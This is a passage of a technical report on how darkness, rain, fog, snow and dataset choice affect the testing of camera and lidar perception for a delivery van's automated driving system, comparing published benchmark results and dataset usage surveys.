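The van's testers will not find equally good data for all 108 cells of their grid, so they need to know which conditions change a detector's score enough to need a separate test. In recent experiments with cameras, darkness consistently lowered scores the most. Results for rain, snow and fog vary more, partly because images of different weather also differ in other ways, such as how large the road users appear.

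### Camera models by weather and light

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* tested five detectors trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. The test set had 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K, plus fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC. Detectors were scored by mAP50, the mean average precision with a required IoU of 0.5. YOLO11m had the highest mAP50 in clear weather.

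*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) tests a segmentation model, REIN, and a detector, EVA-02, using only ACDC, which has clear images as well as adverse ones. The segmentation score is mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and annotated pixels of each class, averaged over the classes. The detection score, AP, is averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is much lower than mAP50. The figures below are percentages, and only those in the same row are comparable.

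| Model and training images | Score | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, clear BDD100K | mAP50 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| REIN, clear ACDC | mIoU | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| REIN, all ACDC conditions | mIoU | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |
| EVA-02, all ACDC conditions | AP | 32.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |

Scores are lowest at night in every row. The five detectors trained on BDD100K lost 50% to 63% of their clear-weather score at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

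These losses are averages that give four classes equal weight, but the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 pedestrians, and only 57 buses and 22 trucks. All three YOLO models found just five of the 22 trucks. For cars and pedestrians alone, YOLO11m's average falls from 73.5 to 53.5, a loss of 27% instead of the published 54%, so about half of the published loss comes from the buses and trucks.

The pedestrian scores are more useful to the van's testers than the overall score. YOLO11m's average precision for pedestrians fell by 35% at night, 24% in rain, and 10% in snow and in fog. Its recall for pedestrians fell from 55% by day to 36% at night. The overall score doesn't show the loss in fog because the detector did better on the 23 buses in the foggy images than on buses in clear weather.

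The rain result is doubtful because the researchers list 1,661 rainy images, but ACDC has only 1,000. They list between 487 and 496 images for each other condition. If the extra rainy images are some of ACDC's clear ones, the true loss in rain is larger than published.

Training on night images closes only part of the gap between night and clear-weather scores. REIN's night score rose 4.3 points when its training data included all conditions, but it was still 16.7 points below its clear-weather score. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes another segmentation model, trained jointly on ACDC's four bad conditions. Its versions scored lowest at night, with 54.9% to 56.0% mIoU, and highest in fog. The developers link the fog result to earlier training on images with artificial fog.

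*ICM* (2026) reports that ACDC's validation set has 406 images for the four bad conditions, or about 100 for each, so smaller differences mean little. REIN's 1.6-point loss in snow, for example, could come from a few difficult scenes.

### Combined conditions and different detectors

Test results can suffer more from combined conditions than from the same conditions separately. *CD-FKD* (2026) reports detection scores for five groups of images: clear day, clear night, rain at dusk, rain at night and fog by day. Scores were lowest for rain at night. This supports testing rainy nights separately, but BDD100K's validation set has only 286 images of them.

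*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tests such combinations more finely, varying fog and darkness over fixed scenes and checking whether three vehicle detectors still reach a minimum F1 score. Of 4,201 combinations, YOLO11s passed 3,007, Faster R-CNN 2,266 and RT-DETR-L 489. YOLO11s also had the highest score on the unaltered scenes, yet in one combination of fog with the strongest darkness it was the only detector to fail, with an F1 of 0.643 against 0.663 and 0.667 for the others.

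When the team also used measurements of one detector to predict where another would fail, the prediction error rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. Published results can therefore help the van's testers decide which cells to examine first, but they cannot replace tests of the van's own detector.

There is much less evidence on how lane detection results change with the conditions. *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that existing lane datasets include rain and a few images of falling snow, but no snow-covered roads. Earlier work on making lane detection more robust did not cover such roads either.

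### Detectors that use lidar

In 2019, Caesar and colleagues compared three detectors on the night scenes of nuScenes. The lidar detector lost 36% of its score, while the two camera detectors lost 55% and 58%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than a camera. Caesar and colleagues note that the night scenes contain very few objects and that poorly visible objects are harder to annotate, which may explain part of the lidar detector's loss.

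In the same comparison, rain had only a small effect on average. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) finds that the rain label in nuScenes has a minimal effect on pedestrian detection, which suggests that the rain in the dataset is too light to show much. A good result on those frames is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform in heavy rain. The paper also finds that weather affected lidar detectors more than camera detectors, especially through false alarms.

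In *CRUISE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give scores by road type as well as by condition. They trained seven multi-sensor systems on 21,402 frames from the aiMotive dataset and tested them on 5,181 validation frames. Their own system scored an average precision of 76.3% on highways, 63.3% in cities, 76.0% at night and 44.2% in rain. All seven did worst in rain, scoring from 40.4% to 45.0%, and second worst in cities.

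This is nearly the reverse of the camera results, where night was worse than rain. A van with lidar and radar still needs a rain test, even if it scores well at night. The size of the rain effect is uncertain, though, because *CRUISE* does not give the number of frames in each group. The rain frames may also have scored badly partly because many of them show cities.

### Twenty-five combinations of route and condition

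*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* separates routes from conditions more clearly because of its grid of 25 combinations. Its researchers annotated 30 images for each combination, 750 in total, with 3,169 boxes. They then ran three models without further training: YOLOv8, a fast detector; Co-DETR, a larger one; and SAM3, a general model that finds whatever a text prompt names.

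The table gives averages of the published AP scores, in percent, excluding the extra well-lit campus recording. Each condition's score is the average over the four routes, and each route's score is the average over the six conditions.

| Images | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
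| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Campus | 34.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Highway | 24.3 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| Residential | 34.5 | 49.7 | 56.0 |
| Rural | 43.6 | 62.3 | 65.9 |

All three models did worst in darkness without lighting, while low light had little effect. Co-DETR, for example, scored 76.4% on the rural route in sunlight and 29.0% without light. The van's testers should therefore separate lit streets from unlit roads, because a detector that passes on the first may fail on the second.

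The route affected YOLOv8's scores more than the condition did. Its average score differed by 19 points between the rural route and the highway, and by 14 points between low light and no light. In fog it scored 16.8% on the highway and 53.1% on the rural route, so a single score for fog would be misleading. All three models scored lowest on the unlit highway, which the researchers attribute to motion blur as well as darkness.

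Results for individual combinations are imprecise because, at about four boxes per image, each combination has roughly 127 objects, of which only about 22 are people. Neither this study nor the others above group results by traffic density, so the van's testers would have to make that comparison themselves.

### What fine-tuning on adverse data changed

The same researchers used SAM3, the best of the three models on average, to label the unannotated keyframes, then fine-tuned YOLOv8 on them. YOLOv8's average score rose from 34.2% to 50.2%. The largest gains were 32.7 points in direct sunlight on the residential route and 28.7 points in fog on the highway.

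The gain is hard to credit to the bad weather in the training data, because the training and test images came from the same recordings. The researchers kept the 750 test images out of training, but they took training images at two frames per second, so a training image could show almost the same scene as a test image taken half a second later. The fine-tuned model may have learned these particular roads, and its gain on new roads could be much smaller.

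The researchers also did not fine-tune a second copy of YOLOv8 on ordinary, well-lit images from the same cameras. Before fine-tuning, the model had not been trained on any images from these cameras, so any images from them might have helped. The largest gain came in sunlight, which fits that explanation, although glare is a difficult condition too. If the van's developers train on adverse-condition data, the testers need data from other roads, or at least other drives.

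### Recent models on underused datasets

Average scores can also miss failures in situations that common datasets rarely include. When Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on Seeing Through Fog and METEOR without fine-tuning it on either, it made errors with traffic lights and right of way, misinterpreted some scenes, and had difficulty with unpredictable road users.

In tests on scenes from other little-used datasets, SAM3 failed to segment or detect several things that are common where the scenes were recorded, including local types of emergency vehicle and road surfaces in bad weather. This affects testing as well as driving, because if a team uses SAM3 to label its data, as in the fine-tuning study, the labels may omit the same objects that other models miss.

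The failures are real, but Yoo and colleagues describe their examples as qualitative and did not run a matching sample from nuScenes. The examples show that the datasets contain scenes worth testing, but not how often the models fail or whether they fail more often on these datasets than on the usual ones. The van's testers could get a failure rate by drawing a few hundred scenes at random and scoring all of them.

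### Separating a condition from its dataset

When a detector scores 68% on clear images from one dataset and 32% on night images from another, the change in conditions is only one cause of the difference. The second dataset was also recorded on other streets with another camera, and its annotators may have followed different rules for small or hidden objects. These differences weaken the comparison between BDD100K and ACDC.

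When a detector scores lower on a second dataset's night images, testing it on that dataset's clear daytime images helps separate the causes. Suppose the detector scores 68% on the clear daytime images of dataset A, 55% on those of dataset B and 32% on B's night images. Of the 36 points lost, 13 come from the change of dataset and 23 from the change from day to night within B.

Differences in test results can be wrongly attributed to weather when the datasets also differ in other ways. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) compares versions of a lidar detector trained on different mixtures of clear, artificially snowy and real snowy data, and finds real bad-weather recordings the most useful for detection in snow. But the clear data came from KITTI and nuScenes and the real snow from the Canadian CADC dataset, so the two also differ in country and sensor. KITTI's lidar, for example, has 64 laser channels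 and CADC's has 32.

Comparing conditions within one dataset removes many of these differences, but not all. EVA-02 scored 53.0% on ACDC's foggy images and 32.3% on its clear ones, but this doesn't show that fog makes road users easier to find, because the objects also differ. Shapiro and colleagues found that the clear images contain the largest share of small objects, and more objects of the difficult classes than the foggy images do. A fairer comparison would use objects of the same class and similar size, such as pedestrians between 50 and 100 pixels tall.

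Lidar data can be just as misleading. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors trained on KITTI's clear-weather data. The test set had 4,100 frames from snowy roads in Michigan, with 30,104 annotated cars. All five detectors found cars better as the snowfall got heavier, and the same trend appeared on CADC after fine-tuning for its different lidar.

To find out why, Yang and Bos used a filter to remove the lidar points that came from falling snow. This raised average precision by 6.7% on the Michigan data, so the falling snow did make detection worse. But the scores still rose with heavier snowfall. Frames with more snow also had more lidar points on each car (a correlation of 0.82 across the snowfall groups), probably because snow lying on the cars makes them bulkier and reflects the laser more evenly than smooth paint. Yang and Bos have not yet tested whether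 pedestrians also become easier to detect, so the result doesn't show that the van is safe in snow.

### Repeated routes and matched pairs

Datasets such as Boreas, Ithaca365 and *DrivIng* repeat a route with the same camera and the same annotation rules, and ACDC matches its bad-weather images with clear ones from the same places. The traffic still changes between visits, which is how ACDC's clear images could have smaller objects than its foggy ones.

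A matched design is meant to control for traffic as well. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) built the CADC+ dataset by looking for a clear-weather partner for each of CADC's 74 snowy sequences. They had more than 400 clear sequences recorded by the same car in the same period, some only a day apart from a snowy one. They gave priority to partners on the same road, then to those with the same direction, the same lane and at least as many other road users. Software calculated how much of each snowy drive the clear one covered, and people chose among the best candidates.

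The two halves match closely but not perfectly. They contain about 90,000 and 82,000 annotated cars, and about 16,000 and 17,000 pedestrians. The team could not closely match 21 of the 74 sequences, and for 15 of these it chose a similar place instead, such as another parking lot. Drivers also go at different speeds in snow, so the frames do not line up exactly.

With these pairs, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues found that snow harms lidar detection in two ways. It adds noise, which more training data cannot remove. It also makes scenes look different from the clear ones a detector has learned, and training on snowy data can reduce this second harm. A developer who sees a low score in snow therefore cannot assume that more training will fix it.

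The van's testers can build rough pairs from existing data. For each rainy night frame in Zenseact, they could choose a dry night frame from the same type of road, with a similar number of pedestrians at similar distances. Each frame's position and time help with the matching and let the testers avoid taking many pairs from one drive. Simulated weather changes only the condition being tested, but the images may not look or behave like real ones.

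### How many separate drives a result needs

Even a well-matched comparison is unreliable if it uses too few drives. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that meets a safety limit in one condition also meets it in another. The limit caps the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts. They chose a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections on clear-weather data, then checked whether the detector still met the limit in rain with the same threshold. They did the same for near and far objects, in both KITTI and nuScenes.

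When every frame was counted as independent, some thresholds clearly failed the limit in rain and at long range. The thresholds that met the limit in these conditions rejected most of the correct detections, which would leave the planner unaware of many real cars. A common summary score for how well the system separates right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so that score alone would not have revealed the failure.

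But frames from one recording resemble one another. When whole recordings were counted instead, neither dataset had enough to show that the detector met or failed any limit. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses a nearby pedestrian on at most 5% of night drives, the van's testers would need at least 59 independent drives with no such miss. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* drives would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 59 drives.

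nuScenes has 150 validation scenes, and if 11.6% of them are at night, like its annotated frames, that makes about 17. Seventeen scenes without a miss would show only that the rate is below about 16%, and less than that if several scenes come from the same evening.

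## Which datasets testing studies use

Researchers who test driving systems keep using the same few datasets. KITTI, the most widely used, has no night, rain or fog. Three reviews provide rough counts of use: one covers papers on ADS testing up to 2022, another covers studies of how simulated tests differ from reality, and the third counts citations of driving datasets in general. The delivery van's testers can use these counts to find datasets with published results to compare with their own, but a popular dataset may still leave most of their grid empty.

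### Testing papers up to 2022

Tang and colleagues collected 181 papers on testing automated driving systems, published between January 2015 and June 2022. They searched titles in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and found 1,041 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 101 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. They found 57 more by following citations, and experts suggested another 23. They excluded preprints.

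Their survey also has a table of 27 datasets for ADS testing, released between 2004 and 2022, with the testing papers that used each one. Counting those papers gives:

| Dataset | What it shows | Testing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity | video frames from urban roads | 8 |
| KITTI | street scenes around Karlsruhe | 7 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 4 |
| Cityscapes | street scenes | 2 |
| Bosch Small Traffic Lights | traffic lights | 2 |
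| NGSIM, BelgiumTS, LISA, GTA5, comma2k19, ApolloScape | various | 1 each |
| 16 others | various | 0 |

The 29 uses come from 25 papers, four of which used two datasets each. Those 25 are only 14% of the 181 papers. More than half of the papers (54%) test whole systems, mostly in simulators, and have less need for recordings.

The table probably misses some uses. For example, it links no testing paper to Waymo Open. But the survey numbers its references in order of first mention, and Waymo Open's number falls among the works on testing perception. The survey must therefore have first mentioned the dataset there, perhaps because one of those papers used it. So a zero in the table doesn't show that no tester ever used the dataset.

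Researchers also had little time to use some of the datasets before the search ended in June 2022. Nine of the 16 without a testing paper came out in 2019 or later, including nuScenes and Waymo Open. The other seven had been out for at least three years: BDD100K, Oxford RobotCar, highD, CityPersons, Mapillary Vistas, Stanford Drone and SYNTHIA, which is synthetic.

Udacity's dataset probably ranks first in large part because Udacity, an online education company, ran a competition to predict steering angles from camera images. Tang and colleagues list the resulting neural networks among the systems that researchers test, so a research group could get both the images and a system to test from one place.

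At least eight of the 25 papers study deliberate attacks, including all four that used GTSRB. Three of those four alter images so that a network misreads them, and the fourth plants manipulated images in the training data. Attack studies use a dataset as a source of ordinary pictures to tamper with, so the researchers have little reason to look for rain or darkness. The number of "testing papers" is therefore a weaker measure of testing in different conditions than it seems.

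### Studies of the gap between simulation and reality

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies, published since 2018, that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated tests and the real world. They found the studies by searching Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, in May 2026 and screening 3,186 publications. In one study, researchers ran an object detector on simulated lidar scans to see how closely the simulator reproduced real ones.

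Simulators dominate here too, with 182 studies naming one and 66 naming a dataset. Nineteen name neither, so 32 must name both and 34 only a dataset. The most common simulator is CARLA, with 45 studies. These are the most common datasets:

| Dataset | Studies |
|---|---|
| KITTI | 18 |
| nuScenes | 10 |
| Cityscapes | 9 |
| Waymo Open | 9 |
| Virtual KITTI | 8 |

Virtual KITTI is a computer-generated copy of some of KITTI's street scenes. Studies of the gap between simulation and reality need a real recording and a simulated version of the same place, and having both may have helped keep KITTI the most used dataset. At least five studies used trajectories from datasets such as NGSIM, highD, rounD and INTERACTION, and at least five used their own data.

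The review leaves out most of the tests that would interest the van's team. For example, it would exclude a study that runs a pedestrian detector on the night scenes of nuScenes, because that involves no simulation. Of the 235 studies it includes, 89 examine the simulator or the test equipment rather than a driving function. These studies use datasets as real-world data to compare against, so accurate sensor data matter more than a wide range of weather.

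Many testers also record data that they don't release. Of the 235 studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, but only seven released a dataset. Some of the vehicle studies probably produced little worth sharing, such as a few braking runs on a test track.

KITTI is the only dataset near the top of both counts. Udacity fell from eight papers in the first to fewer than five in the second, while nuScenes rose from none to ten and Waymo Open from none to nine. Part of the change must be due to timing, since nuScenes and Waymo Open were new when Tang and colleagues did their search. The reviews also cover different kinds of study, so the two counts do not show a clear trend.

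### How many datasets exist, and how often papers cite them

The number of published datasets depends on what counts as one. Tang and colleagues have the smallest list, with 27. *Perspective, Survey and Trends* (Ji, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) lists 70 from 2000 to 2020 that could support virtual tests of automated driving, 84% of them from Europe and the United States. A 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues covers 265.

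*A list of datasets on ad-datasets* (Bogdoll, 2023) contains 256 datasets as of June 2023. It is the printed version of a website where users can filter datasets and suggest corrections. The list includes synthetic datasets, drone recordings and new labels for old recordings. Ten entries have "KITTI" in their names, and most of those reuse or alter existing KITTI data. Bosch's traffic-light dataset appears twice under slightly different names, so the total needs checking before anyone quotes it.

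Yoo and colleagues made by far the largest count, finding more than 600 papers that introduce real-world driving datasets (their main text gives 647 and their appendix 642). They started from five highly cited datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes, Waymo Open and BDD100K, because they expected many later dataset papers to cite at least one of them. A search on Semantic Scholar, a literature database, returned over 26,000 papers that did.

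A language model then read each paper's title and abstract and judged whether the paper introduced a newly recorded real-world driving dataset. People checked the selected papers and removed simulations, relabelled versions of old data and other derivative works. About one paper in 40 remained.

This method makes the count too low in some ways and too high in others. It misses any dataset whose paper cites none of the five, or whose abstract barely mentions the data. The human check could remove papers the model had wrongly accepted, but not recover those it had wrongly rejected. The instructions also excluded data filmed only by drones, which would rule out highD and rounD. The count may be too high because a paper could qualify with a small dataset collected alongside a new method. Titles and abstracts also rarely show whether anyone can still download the data, so a tester will probably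 find fewer than 647 working downloads.

Yoo and colleagues then used citations to estimate how much each dataset matters to other researchers. A few datasets receive the great majority of citations, while hundreds receive few or none. Datasets from the United States and Germany are cited most. China has produced the most datasets, but they are cited less, which Yoo and colleagues think may be partly due to problems with access and licences.

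Citations are a poor measure of use, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge. A paper may cite KITTI in its introduction without using the data, or use a dataset without citing it, for example through a question set that someone else built on it. Older datasets have had longer to collect citations. Citation counts also combine papers that use a dataset for training with papers that use it for testing.

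More than 26,000 papers cite at least one of the five starting datasets, but the table by Tang and colleagues links only nine testing papers to them, seven to KITTI and two to Cityscapes. The two searches cover different periods and the table is incomplete, but either could explain only a small part of so large a difference. The clearest example is BDD100K, which is among the five because so many papers cite it, but has no testing paper in the table and fewer than five studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

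One would expect work on adapting driving software to new cities to use a wider range of data, but Yoo and colleagues observe that it also usually relies on the standard datasets. Researchers who want questions about driving scenes, or tests with rare events, often add them to an existing dataset instead of using other recordings. Each addition makes the original dataset more useful and attracts more users. Results on familiar benchmarks are also easier to publish.

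Researchers may reasonably use the same few datasets because these are more reliable, in which case low use would suggest poor quality. Yoo and colleagues consider this objection but reply that nobody has a systematic way to separate the poor datasets from the good but specialised ones. That seems right, so a low citation count should not rule a dataset out. The van's testers would have to check a little-known dataset more thoroughly, though, because few others will have reported its errors.

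### Use compared with coverage

The next table shows the two usage counts alongside the shares of rain, fog and night, and adds some well-covered datasets. A dash means no published share is available.

| Dataset | Testing papers (Tang and colleagues) | Gap studies (Lambertenghi and colleagues) | Rain % | Fog % | Night % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 7 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cityscapes | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
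| nuScenes | 0 | 10 | 19.4 | – | 11.6 |
| Waymo Open | 0 | 9 | 0.6 | – | 10.2 |
| BDD100K | 0 | under 5 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| Zenseact | not listed | under 5 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 19.0 |

Zenseact came out in 2023, too late for the first count. Zenseact and BDD100K have the largest shares of night images, but each appears in fewer than five studies in the second count. In that count, KITTI and Cityscapes account for 27 of the 46 uses of the four most-used real datasets, and both contain only dry daytime driving.

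For the van, this would leave most of the grid empty. Dry daytime driving takes up 12 of its 108 cells, one for each combination of three traffic levels and four road types. KITTI and Cityscapes could fill no more than these 12, however many images they had. nuScenes and Waymo Open add rain, dusk and night, which raises the limit to 72 cells. The remaining 36 are fog cells, and none of the four datasets has a documented share of fog. Seeing Through Fog was recorded for these conditions, but it is not among the 27 datasets of Tang and colleagues or the most used ones in the newer review.

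Tang and colleagues note that the datasets they list cover many conditions. They cite nuScenes and the Ford dataset for different weather, comma2k19 and highD for motorways, inD for intersections, and CityPersons and Stanford Drone for pedestrian detection. Of these seven, only comma2k19 has a testing paper in their table, and it has just one. The three traffic-sign datasets have six uses between them. Few testers used the available variety, which Tang and colleagues attribute to limits of the datasets, such as support for a single task.

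Ji and colleagues give a useful comparison because they recommended datasets by condition. They sorted 98 papers into 15 factors that affect a test, such as weather or road layout, and listed difficult scenes and typical datasets for most of them. These are the recommendations for the four kinds of condition in the van's grid:

| Condition | Difficult scenes | Recommended datasets |
|---|---|---|
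| Weather | blizzard, heavy fog, torrential rain | ApolloScape, DR(eye)VE, FLIR |
| Light | night, shadow, direct sunlight | Daimler Urban, NightOwls, SYNTHIA |
| Road layout | intersections, roundabouts, country roads | BDD100K, UTBM RobotCar, Málaga |
| Traffic | heavy or fast traffic, dangerous intersections | Daimler Urban, BDD100K, KAIST Urban |

Of the ten datasets in the table, only ApolloScape has a testing paper in the survey by Tang and colleagues, and seven are not on the survey's list. Testing studies use KITTI, Udacity, nuScenes and Cityscapes, which are among the 70 datasets that Ji and colleagues reviewed, but Ji and colleagues recommend none of the four for any of the 15 factors. Recommendation and use agree only for traffic signs, where Ji and colleagues suggest GTSRB and LISA, which testing studies also use.

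The recommendations are not a reliable guide to choosing datasets, however. Ji and colleagues don't say how much of each condition a dataset contains. ApolloScape may not suit weather testing, since surveys disagree about whether it contains rain. DR(eye)VE has varied weather, but it was recorded to study where drivers look, so it is of little help in counting missed pedestrians. SYNTHIA's images are computer-generated. Some of these datasets probably went unused for good reasons.

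Testing studies seem to have mostly overlooked NightOwls, which has 279,000 images and was made for detecting pedestrians at night, the van's main problem. Tang and colleagues do not list it, and fewer than five of the studies in the newer review name it. The van's testers should look at it early and check its labels and camera before relying on it.

Simulators could in principle make up for missing conditions, and far more studies name a simulator than a dataset, but the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Tang and colleagues describe work in which steering networks made similar errors on simulated and real images, which suggests that simulated images can replace real ones. They also describe a comparison of an object detector's results on a real proving ground and in two simulators, in four kinds of weather. The real and simulated results differed more at night and in rain, two of the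 conditions that popular datasets lack, than by day.

### What practitioners say about their tests

These counts come from published papers, and companies publish only some of their tests. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people who work on ADS testing about their methods, recruiting them through personal contacts and by emailing contributors to related software projects on GitHub. Of the 100, 59% worked at research institutes.

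The answers suggest that academic papers give a lopsided view of testing. About 53% of industry respondents concentrated on real-world testing, while 62% of academic researchers used simulators, most often CARLA. Across all respondents, 74% did closed-loop tests and 55% did offline tests. Many did both, and offline testing was more common in industry. Companies may never publish the tests they run on recorded video, so offline testing is probably more common than the reviews indicate.

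The survey has less information on which recordings people use. Among respondents who tested single modules, such as perception, about 61% used data-driven methods, which include any approach that relies on real-world data, even a company's private recordings. Liao and colleagues report that V2X-Sim and V2X-Seq are common public datasets among users of communication between vehicles. Both are specialised collections for vehicles that exchange data with one another or with roadside equipment.

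In answers to follow-up questions, 59% of respondents said datasets had too little variety in rare and extreme situations. One wanted cases such as "pedestrians suddenly appearing to cross the road in blizzard weather", and another described an animal running in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night. The respondents who said this were split almost evenly between industry and research institutes.

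Some tests need bad weather and a sudden event together, which is much rarer than either alone. The popular datasets KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and Waymo Open contain no snowfall. The Canadian CADC dataset does, but it is probably too small to include many people who step out in front of the car. A tester who needs a pedestrian stepping out in snow would have to stage it, simulate it or search a much larger archive of winter driving.

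## Whether a dataset can test the component at hand

A dataset can cover the right weather and roads and still be unable to test a component, because its labels, sensors or images do not suit that component. Tang and colleagues think such limitations explain why testers ignore many of the 27 datasets in their survey. For example, they say rounD and openDD show only roundabouts, and SYNTHIA and GTA5 contain computer-generated images that may not be realistic enough. They also think testers favour KITTI and Udacity because these support many tasks, but that explanation fits only KITTI. A narrow dataset is also often the best choice for a narrow test.

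### Datasets made for one task

GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each image is a close-up of one sign, so a tester can check whether a network confuses a 30 km/h limit with an 80 km/h limit, but not whether a detector would find the sign on a busy street. CityPersons adds pedestrian boxes to the street images of Cityscapes. It also supports only one task, pedestrian detection, which is the one the van's team needs. The team would still reject it because its images were taken in dry weather during the day.

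To test the van's lane detection as well, the team would need labels for the lane markings, usually a line along each marking or a mask of its pixels. Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann (2025), in *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found over 40 lane datasets and reviewed the 20 that anyone can obtain and that label lanes directly. KITTI's road images, 579 in all, outline only the road area. They can test whether a network recognises the road surface, but not whether it finds the line between two lanes. The other datasets label the lanes themselves, but under very different conditions. These are some of the larger or better-known ones:

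| Dataset | Annotated frames | Roads | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | under 7,000 | American highways | good weather, various times of day |
| CULane | 133,235 | city, rural and highway, Beijing | about 20% night |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | city, suburb, highway | rain, snow, fog, day and night |
| CurveLanes | 150,000 | city and highway, mostly bends | day and night, wet roads, no rain |
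| Once-3DLanes | about 213,000 | city, suburb, highway, China | rain, day and night |
| OpenLane | 197,788 | city, suburb, highway, United States | rain, fog, day and night |
| SDLane | 43,000 | city and highway, South Korea | clear, daytime |
| SnowyLane | 80,000 | simulated rural roads, Germany | snow on the road |

Seventeen of the 20 datasets consist entirely of real recordings, and the review mentions rain in only four of them. One of the four, TRoM, has 712 frames. Another, OpenLane, adds lane labels to Waymo Open, where about 0.6% of the data show rain. The review mentions rural roads in two of the 17, CULane and TVTLane, but doesn't mention rain in either. A team that needs lane markings on wet rural roads will therefore probably have to sort BDD100K's images by position to find suitable ones.

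Datasets also label lanes by different rules. CULane's annotators marked lanes even where other vehicles hid them, so a detector that reports only visible markings will seem to miss some. Software generated the labels for Llamas, a dataset of American highways, from maps and lidar data, and some of the labels are wrong.

nuScenes comes with detailed maps, and a tester could project their lane lines into the camera images. Gamerdinger and colleagues advise against this because any error in the car's estimated position moves the lines, and different teams may end up with different labels. The effect can be large. If the car's estimated heading is wrong by one degree, a line 30 metres ahead shifts sideways by about half a metre, several times the width of the marking.

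### Datasets that show one kind of place

rounD and openDD, the drone recordings of roundabouts, have no view from a car. Tang and colleagues consider them useful only for validating how a system plans its behaviour at roundabouts, but the data can also test trajectory prediction. The tester gives the predictor the first few seconds of each path and compares its forecast with the rest.

For the van's roundabouts, rounD and openDD are far better than nuScenes, which has only three where traffic runs in the right direction. But rounD and openDD were filmed by drones, which also record road users hidden from the van, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. A predictor given these complete paths therefore has an easier job than it would have on the road. One remedy is to choose a recorded car to stand in for the van, work out what would have been visible from it, and withhold the rest from the predictor.

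### Why testers chose KITTI and Udacity

KITTI supports many tasks. Yoo and colleagues list estimating depth from two cameras, the motion of pixels between frames and the car's own movement, as well as detecting objects. Testing papers that use KITTI include work on camera detectors, lidar detectors and systems that combine the two.

The part of Udacity's data that Ul Haq and colleagues used has 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images from two dashboard videos. Each image has one label, the steering angle that the human driver chose. At 20 frames a second, the test video lasts less than five minutes, and all of it is sunny. Udacity has also published some images with boxes drawn around objects, but the eight testing papers that use its data all test steering networks.

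The more likely reason for the Udacity dataset's popularity is that its competition also produced networks to test. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for other public steering networks to add to their three, but those they found either made much larger errors or did not work with their simulator. If so few networks are available, testing papers will keep using the data those networks were built for.

A dataset that supports many tasks may still go unused. BDD100K has labels for objects, lanes and drivable road, among other things, but no testing paper in the survey uses it. GTSRB supports only one task, yet four papers use it, twice as many as use Cityscapes. Testers need labels that match the component's output, so a dataset with a narrow scope can still be useful.

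### Missing, sparse and mismatched labels

NVIDIA's large dataset has no public annotations. *Towards Safer Cities* lists it with zero object classes, compared with 23 for nuScenes and 27 for TruckScenes, so the van's team would have to label the pedestrians itself.

Other datasets have too few labelled frames to test some components. TuSimple's clips are 20 frames long, with one labelled frame in each, and BDD100K has boxes for one image per video. This is enough to test a detector that uses single images. It is also enough for a detector that uses several frames, which can run on the unlabelled video and be scored only on the labelled frame. But a tracker has to recognise the same person from one frame to the next, so testing it requires labels in consecutive frames. Yoo and colleagues write that many datasets' annotations are also too sparse or coarse for trajectory prediction.

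Some components need continuous recordings. Chauffeur, one of the Udacity steering networks, uses the previous 100 images, or five seconds of video, to predict each steering angle. A collection of separate photographs cannot test it, even if they cover many kinds of weather.

Class definitions cause less obvious errors. Cityscapes and BDD100K distinguish pedestrians from riders, whereas many general-purpose detectors report anyone on a bicycle as a "person". Suppose the test images show 100 pedestrians and 40 cyclists, and the detector finds 80 pedestrians and 30 cyclists. If the tester compares its "person" boxes with the pedestrian labels only, the 30 cyclists count as false alarms. Precision is then 80 in 110, or 73%, although every box surrounds a real person. The tester has to decide before the test which classes to merge or ignore.

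Datasets also differ in how much of a partly hidden person the box covers. If a parked car hides a pedestrian from the waist down, the box covers the whole body in some datasets and only the visible half in others. The smaller box covers half of the larger one, so their IoU is 0.5. KITTI counts a pedestrian detection as correct only if the IoU is above 0.5, so by that standard a detector that learned one rule would be marked wrong on every such person in a dataset that follows the other.

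### Sensors unlike the vehicle's own

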